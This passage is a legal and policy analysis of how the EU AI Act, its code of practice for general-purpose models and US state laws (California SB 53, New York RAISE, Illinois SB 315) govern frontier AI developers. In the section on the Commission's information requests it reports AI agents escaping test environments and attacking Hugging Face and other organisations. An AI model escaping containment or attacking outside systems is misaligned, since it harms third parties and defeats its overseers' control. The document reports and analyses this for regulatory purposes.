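Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC draft the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, that the public cannot find out who the experts represent, and that texts with the status of EU law should meet EU principles of openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

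In May 2025, before the complaint, the group had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was responsible for the risk-management standard. The Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

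In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepts that it must monitor the standard-setting process and check the result. It notes that seven of its officials are registered as observers, that the standards bodies must report on how they involve smaller companies and civil society, and that it can refuse to cite a standard. But it describes standardisation as a private activity driven by the market and consensus, and says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standards bodies follow the right procedure and the text matches the law.

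The reply is convincing about the Commission's formal powers. A company can't give itself a presumption of conformity by writing a standard, because the Commission has to approve the text first. The committee is also open to other interests. Smith counted 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies. CEN and CENELEC say that no earlier European work on AI standards has drawn such wide participation.

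It is less convincing about content. Technical detail is hard to separate from legal substance in a standard that tells companies how to decide what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. A lax procedure could match every sentence of Article 9 and still protect people poorly. If the Commission checks only for alignment with the law, it may have no ground for rejecting a standard that contains such a procedure.

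The lack of information about affiliations is also hard to reconcile with detailed monitoring, since officials who attend a committee's meetings for years presumably have some idea of who employs its members. Without a list of affiliations, outsiders cannot test the main accusation, that large companies dominate the committee. They may well do so, because CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts and few charities can spare a specialist for several years. The October 2025 decision to give six drafts to people who were already active would tend to favour whoever had been able to attend until then. Publishing a list would take little effort and would help the standards bodies if the accusation is wrong.

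The problem would be worse for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they hold most of the relevant expertise. That is a reason to include their engineers on a committee and to tell the public that they are on it.

### General-purpose models

Article 40(1) already allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have requested any. Its 2025 request concerns only high-risk systems, as do the new requests that the Omnibus orders, and in May 2026 the Commission still described the standards under development as being for high-risk systems. The Commission therefore cannot yet adopt common specifications for these models under Article 41, because it can do so only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have failed to supply a suitable one.

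EN 18286 does not address Chapter V of the Act, which requires frontier developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. A frontier developer that sells recruitment software built on its own model could use the standard for that product, but its Chapter V duties for the model are separate.

A presumption would also work differently for these duties. For most high-risk systems, the Commission cites the standard, but national authorities supervise the products and can find fault with one that follows it. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so it would have to argue that a model was dangerous even though the developer had followed a standard the Commission itself had approved. Officials might hesitate to do that, and the developer's lawyers would use the approval in its defence.

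A further difficulty is that a presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the authority, which loses if nobody can establish whether the standard was good enough. The British duty instead requires the firm to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. Putting the burden on the authority is tolerable for toys, because a laboratory can test the toy. But if a standard prescribed a weak test for whether a model can help to make a biological weapon, the Commission might need to invent a better test before it could rebut the presumption.

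A narrow first request could avoid the worst of this. The presumption applies only to the extent that a standard covers a requirement, so the Commission could ask for standards on securing model weights and reporting serious incidents, where outsiders can check much of what a company does. It could leave evaluations of dangerous capabilities without a presumption until the tests improve. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on the code of practice for general-purpose models, though the Omnibus preamble confirms that the code does not grant a presumption of conformity.

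## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The code of practice is the only officially recognised document a frontier developer can follow to show that it complies with the AI Act, because the Commission has not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Two provisions give the code legal effect. Article 53(4) concerns the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Article 55(2) concerns the extra duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk. These providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

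A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means of compliance. Signing a code is voluntary, but the duties in the two articles apply whether or not a provider signs.

### What following the code proves

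Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act give a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, not to those that sign the code. In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council ruled out such a presumption for codes and described their legal effect as limited. Some commentators credit the code with more legal force than this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign, and said regulators would assume that a signatory complied with the Act (CSET 2025).

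If independent researchers argue that a signatory's test for biological risks was too weak, the Commission does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity. It can apply Article 55 directly and treat the signatory's adherence to the code as one piece of evidence.

The code also has less force against a signatory that breaks it than an approved code has in Britain. There, a company that departs from an approved code must prove that it met its duty in another way. The AI Act has no such rule. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not just for breaking the code. A signatory that skipped a measure could still argue that it satisfied Article 55 by other means, though this would be awkward for a company that had chosen to rely on the code to show compliance.

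### Thirteen drafters and nine months

Codes of practice were a late addition to the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators for the EU institutions apparently took up the idea in the closed talks that settled the final text.

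The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and opened a consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs then wrote the text in four working groups (Farrell and Emborg, 2025). Most were computer scientists or AI governance researchers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

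The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. They held separate workshops with the companies that would have to comply. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. On 1 August, the Commission published assessments by the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Both found the code adequate. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day.

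The chairs who drafted the code could adopt a measure that most participants opposed, whereas European standards committees need consensus. This difference probably helps to explain why the chairs finished in under a year while the standards for high-risk systems took much longer.

This speed made it harder to say who was responsible for the code. The AI Office chose the chairs and advised them, the chairs wrote the text, companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board judged it adequate. Nobody held a formal vote on the content. Companies had better access to the chairs than civil society groups did, because only providers have to carry out the measures and they know the technology best. But outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the companies influenced the text, because the chairs may not disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's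 permission.

### What a signatory promises

The code's Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models and contain one commitment each. The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Farrell and Emborg, about eleven companies worldwide had such models in August 2025.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety and security framework, stating how it will assess risks, when it will re-evaluate a model, who is responsible, and how much risk it will accept. This document resembles the frontier framework that California requires large developers to publish.

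The company then has to identify the risks of each model before releasing it in the EU or updating it significantly. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of human control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. The scenarios must account for what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how closely people supervise it.

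In the analysis stage, the company gathers evidence from research papers, training data, incident databases and interviews. It also runs state-of-the-art evaluations, such as uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and severe each harm would be.

The company compares these estimates with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. For example, a company might have decided not to release a model that gives beginners substantial help with growing a pathogen unless certain safeguards were in place. If a new model reaches that tier, the company adds the safeguards and repeats the assessment. It may go ahead only when it finds every systemic risk acceptable.

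CSET considers it critical that the code requires companies to set these tiers in advance, because a company then cannot adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release. This is an improvement on deciding case by case. But a company can revise its tiers between models, so the AI Office has to notice when a company has quietly become more tolerant of risk.

Before releasing a model, the company gives the AI Office a model report explaining why it judged the risks acceptable, with supporting evidence. Afterwards it keeps monitoring the model and updates the report if the risks change. It must also report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for some other harms. The company must keep its records for at least ten years and protect employees who report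 concerns.

According to CSET, a company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if the model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside researchers often find weaknesses that a company has missed, but under the code they will seldom have the material to do so. Nearly all the checking therefore falls to the AI Office.

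### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms that are unlikely to have trained a model with systemic risk. Chinese developers did not sign the code.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Act does not provide for this choice. It lets providers without systemic-risk models limit themselves to the Article 53 duties, which is the opposite case. But the Commission accepts partial signatures, and a company loses the benefits of the code only for the chapters it leaves out. In practice, then, companies can treat the chapters as three separate codes.

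Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act's scope. The complaint about uncertainty is weak, because a company that refuses to sign has to work from the wording of Article 55, which is much vaguer than the code.

The complaint that the code exceeds the Act's scope has more merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate and adversarially test their models, but it does not state that outsiders must do this. The code calls for independent external evaluators in many cases. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the Act itself requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Portuguese business paper ECO reported her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar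 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission reads Article 55 this way, it will in effect hold Meta to part of a code that Meta rejected.

The Commission could answer that a code has to be more specific than the law it explains, and that Meta is free to choose other methods that work equally well. That answer is reasonable as long as officials really consider alternatives, but if they treat each measure in the code as a minimum requirement, signing is effectively no longer voluntary.

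### The advantages of signing

The Commission set out how it would treat the two groups in guidelines published in July 2025. According to Farrell and Emborg, it promised to trust signatories more and said it would focus on whether they follow the code.

| | Signatory | Provider outside the code |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | They apply in full | They apply in full |
| How it shows compliance | It follows the code | It must demonstrate adequate alternative means |
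| What the Commission mainly checks | Whether the provider keeps its commitments | Whether the provider's own methods are adequate |
| Requests for information | Probably fewer | Probably more, and more detailed |
| Size of a fine | The Commission may reduce it because of commitments in the code | It gets no reduction on this ground |

These advantages rest on policy more than law. The Commission can change its guidelines, and nothing in them stops it from investigating a signatory. The advantages are still valuable to a company that would otherwise have to design its own compliance method and persuade officials to accept it.

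### The Commission's powers over model providers

The Commission could not force anyone to comply during the first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, the Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing this date. The law firm WSGR notes that providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

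Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three Commission powers of increasing severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

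Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. The 3% maximum also applies to model providers that refuse information or access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for such refusals, but that figure comes from the Act's rules on AI systems.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also settle a case by accepting a provider's commitments to address a systemic risk and making them binding. For example, a company that had ignored the code's provisions on external testing might promise to give outside specialists a month to test each new model. The Commission could then hold the company to that promise even if it had never signed the code.

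The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, which are informal discussions with providers, and will use its formal powers where the dialogues fall short (European Commission, 2026). This makes sense while test methods are immature, because officials can learn how a company reached its conclusions without having to prove a breach, but it also helps companies that want to delay.

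The AI Office's staffing partly determines whether the threat behind the dialogues is credible. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that at least 160 people should work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council provided that the Office should receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. They also gave the Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems, so any new staff will have more work to do.

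The Office has some outside help. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The two channels may matter most in practice, since employees and business customers can see problems that a model report leaves out.

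### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. One group of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

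The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead recipients. Under the rules the Omnibus added for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. A provider that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

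The Commission's next requests concerned attacks by AI models during tests. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the code. The Commission asked them about the incidents in October, and on 6 November it also asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

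Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but ECO quotes her as saying that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This seriously weakens any duty to report incidents, whether under the Act or the code. A five-day deadline runs only from when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a company with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one.

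Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents at all, because it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The Commission could argue that a company which already sells a systemic-risk model must manage the risks of testing it. That argument is harder to make about an experimental model the company has never released.

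The code does not settle whether the Act covers the tests. Signatories promise to check that risks are acceptable before continuing development, so a badly contained test may well break a commitment. But the Commission can impose fines only for infringing the Act. If a court held that the Act did not cover the tests, a signatory that broke its promises about them would face no legal sanction for doing so.

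In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A case would probably test how far signing the code protects a company. It could also put Bengio in an unusual position, because he helped write the code and sits on the scientific panel that supports the AI Office. He knows what the drafters intended, but a signatory accused of misreading the code might object to accepting his interpretation.

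### Losing general validity

The original Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their conclusions. In the second, the Commission could approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a binding decision that member states' representatives must first examine.

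Farrell and Emborg called the legal implications of general validity unclear. On a strong reading, all providers, including those that had not signed the code, could have demonstrated compliance only by reference to it. On a weaker reading, the implementing act would only have confirmed that signatories could rely on the code. The Commission does not appear to have used its power to give the code general validity.

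The Omnibus removed the provision for approving a code by implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking the utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a code with such limited legal effect did not need an implementing act. Commentaries from before July 2026, including CSET's, often describe that act as the final step in approving the code, which is no longer correct.

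After the change, Article 56(6) no longer mentions approval, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require a provider that does not adhere to an "approved" code to show alternative means of compliance. The wording was already a problem because only the second procedure used the word "approve". A literal reader could have argued in 2025 that no approved code existed and that signatories had nothing to rely on. The Commission took the view that a positive assessment was enough.

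Recital 41 now supports that view, because it refers to providers relying on codes "assessed as adequate". (It cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, but this is evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).) An approved code is therefore best understood as one that the Commission has found adequate. The August 2025 assessments presumably still count, although the AI Office and the Board made them under the old procedure.

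The Omnibus did not change Article 56(9), which lets the Commission impose common rules on all providers by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The drafters met the deadline, so only the second condition could still apply. A provider might argue that this condition also expired in 2025, but the article does not clearly attach the date to it, and the Commission has a continuing duty to monitor how well codes work.

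As a result, the Commission can no longer extend a code it considers good to companies that refused to sign. It can write binding rules for everyone only after finding the code inadequate, and that finding would also remove the basis signatories rely on. The Commission is unlikely to do this to most of the industry to reach Meta. It can still question Meta under Article 91 and, if Meta's alternative methods prove inadequate, require it under Article 93 to comply with the Act.

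The code could also fall behind the technology. The Commission must keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives, so in theory it could withdraw its positive assessment of an outdated text. But it would have good reason to update the text first, because withdrawal would mean every signatory suddenly needed another way to show compliance. The code envisages a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by July 2027.

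## US state laws and the developer's own published framework

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, whereas a company that signs the EU code takes on commitments that thirteen outsiders wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since enacted much of its text.

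This legal route differs from the five older ones, in which the standard comes from outside the company, from a committee, a profession or a court. OSHA does accept a chemical company's internal standard, but only if it represents recognised practice, and SB 53 has no such condition. The closest precedent is probably a 2003 California privacy law, which requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy. A site that breaks its own policy can be breaking the law.

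### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to comply.

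The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Advice on building a conventional bomb would not count, even if the bomb killed more than 50 people.

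A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework that describes its approach to ten topics. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models inside the company. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years.

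Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company is liable if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. Even for a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that skipped a promised test on three models might face one penalty or three.

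The Attorney General will not usually know whether a company has run the tests it promised, so enforcement will depend heavily on employees reporting breaches. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of a statute. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its own framework, so an engineer who reports a skipped test now has that protection. SB 53 also protects staff who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger, even when their employer has broken no rule.

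### The force an outside standard gains

The first topic a framework must cover is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the developer only has to describe its approach. The Act names no standard and does not assign any official to decide which ones count. Fryc reads the clause as a duty to disclose whether and how far a developer uses outside standards. On that reading, a company could write that it has considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided not to follow it. The Attorney General might argue that a company that incorporates no standards has not described an approach to incorporating them, but a court would probably ask why the legislature had not required it to incorporate some.

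Fryc describes two Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, that would require developers to adopt a framework incorporating or considering outside standards. The law Illinois enacted uses California's wording instead.

Under SB 53, a standard becomes binding only if the developer promises to follow it. Suppose a framework states that the company protects its model weights according to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. That standard requires internal audits, so if the company stops doing them, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the company had written that its security "draws on" ISO/IEC 27001, the Attorney General would have had very little to enforce. The company also decides whether to commit to one edition or to whichever is current, a choice that legislators make under the older routes.

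Following a demanding standard creates no presumption that a company has complied with the Act, and the more specific promises the company makes, the more ways it can break the law. The Act excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less than it intends to do.

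Incident reporting is an exception, because California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it follows the document, and breaks California law if it doesn't. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that the state could not rebut the presumption. Only federal documents qualify, so a standard from ISO or a report from the Frontier Model Forum could gain this status only if a federal document adopted it.

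### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 came into force, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

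It is doubtful that the Act covered the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the California law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The Attorney General could argue that both are frontier frameworks, since the Act defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic could reply that the Act binds it only to the framework it published to comply. If that reading is right, a developer can keep its most demanding promises in a document that the Attorney General cannot enforce. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to that document, so a company could not safely advertise a pledge it did not intend to keep.

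If the pledge had been in the binding framework, Anthropic would have risked a penalty for continuing development past the point at which it had promised to pause. But it could have removed the pledge at any time. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the Act does not specify what counts as a good enough reason, so Anthropic could have justified the removal by saying that its competitors had not paused, provided that was true.

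SB 53 would therefore have required only an explanation. That is still better than the position before 2026, because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework. It has to change the text first, and employees, customers and journalists can then see which commitments it has dropped.

Even this protection has a gap, because the 30 days begin when the company changes its framework. Read literally, the Act would let a company weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The company would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, which might reveal the change, but the Act does not require the summary to mention it.

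New York and Illinois have copied the 30-day rule. A legislature that wanted to hold companies to their pledges could delay any weakening of a framework by several months, or keep the original version in force for models already in training. A company could still weaken its framework, but not to escape a pledge that had become inconvenient for a project already under way.

### New York and Illinois

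New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, but lawmakers amended it before it could take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the signing of the amendments to 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says they replaced much of the original text with California's. The first version applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The amended version uses California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

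Commentators disagree about whether New York will require more of a developer's framework than California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework duties identical, whereas Kodama and Chen write that New York requires more detail. Both states list the same ten topics, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. This wording supports Kodama and Chen, although the difference will matter little until someone decides how much detail is enough.

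A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, so it could require a framework to state which test result triggers which safeguard. A rule that made developers adopt a particular test or standard would be harder to justify, because the Act lets the office consider further requirements for reporting and publication, and the Act's examples all concern information.

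The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows nearly all of California's wording but also requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
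| What the framework must describe | The developer's approach to ten topics | In detail, how the developer handles the same topics | The developer's approach to the same topics |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
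| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| General power to make detailed rules | No | Yes, for the new office | No |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and to share the cost of administering the law. A developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. These requirements at least give officials a list of the companies they are supposed to supervise and money to fund that work.

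### What an auditor measures against

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in any state. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

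Auditors will have more information than anyone else outside the company. The developer must give them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

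However, section 10 sets no level of safety against which to judge a model. Auditors can check that a framework covers the ten topics and that the company follows it and has published the required reports. They do not have to decide whether the thresholds are low enough or the promised tests are adequate.

When auditors check companies against their own frameworks, a company that sets itself a higher standard can get a worse report for the same amount of testing. For example, two companies might each give an outside team four days to attack a new model. If one company's framework promises the team two weeks, its auditor must report a deviation, while the other company's auditor may find nothing wrong if its framework promises only "external testing where appropriate".

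Illinois does refer to outside practice for auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Like the chemical safety rule, this requirement relies on recognised good practice, but it governs how auditors work and does not set how safe the model must be. The phrase comes from accountancy, where auditors have detailed standards for examining a company's accounts. No comparable standards exist for examining a frontier model, because methods for auditing AI safety are still immature.

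The audit clause also shows how much the companies influenced these laws. Lawmakers clarified what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. These changes made the duty more workable but left the content of a framework to the developer.

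California considered a compulsory audit before Illinois did. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in its comparison *Toward a Federal Framework* that legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The enacted law only requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about such evaluators.

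The first of these, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations. It became Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state will decide which outside bodies qualify to assess AI systems, but descriptions of what they will assess differ somewhat. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that they will assess compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, that would include SB 53 and therefore the developer's own framework, which raises the same difficulty as in Illinois. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes more general assessments of safety, risk and safeguards. Those would need criteria from outside the company, and whoever supplied them would in effect be writing a standard.

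The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The legislative summary published by CalMatters gives a deadline of 1 January 2029 and describes the registry as "allowing" auditors to register. CIO Dive reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. These standards help customers find honest auditors but don't specify how safe a model should be.

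Neither California law appears to require a frontier developer to hire anyone to assess its models. A developer could take on that obligation by promising in its framework that a qualified organisation will assess every new model. SB 53 would then require the assessments until the developer changed its framework.

### The duty of care that legislators dropped

Earlier versions of these laws contained a test that did not depend on the company's promises. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill's factors for judging reasonable care included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies that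 made similarly powerful models.

Under that bill, a company with a weak framework could have broken the law even if it had followed that framework exactly. The Attorney General could also have used an outside standard to show what a careful developer does, whether or not the company had adopted it. Poor practice across the industry would not have been a complete defence, because the bill treated the quality of a company's protocol and its comparison with competitors' as separate factors.

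Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The bill, which CSIS says faced considerable industry opposition, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer bills CSIS examined, in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, includes this requirement.

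New York's legislature took a similar approach in June 2025. The first version of RAISE prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was in one respect stricter than a duty to follow good procedures, because a company that had done all its tests might still have had to withhold a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit among the Act's original duties. The text that takes effect in 2027 omits both the prohibition and the audit.

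Both legislatures kept a trace of the older approach in their laws' introductory findings, where they declare that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". Findings can help a court interpret an ambiguous clause, but they impose no duty. A large developer can therefore comply with SB 53 or RAISE while releasing a model that a careful company would have held back, provided that its framework allowed the release and it was honest about the risk. Both laws leave the developer's other legal duties intact, so it could still be sued for negligence if the model hurt someone.

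CSIS concludes from this history that the strictest proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. The California legislature made a similar point in its findings, describing published frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. SB 53 mainly adds a penalty for companies that publish no framework or break the one they have.

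### Knowledge and speed against self-interest

Letting developers write the first draft of their own rules has several advantages. They know which tests have become too easy for their models and which safeguards attackers have defeated. They can also add a better test to their frameworks the same week they discover it, while the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took more than three years. Because the frameworks are public, independent researchers can compare them and ask why one company tests for a danger that another ignores.

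A legislature that wrote detailed rules now might also choose badly. But SB 53 lacks the broad safety principle that Schuett and colleagues would start from, and it provides for much less monitoring than they call for. Rules that developers write for themselves are easier to defend as a supplement to such a principle than as a replacement for it.

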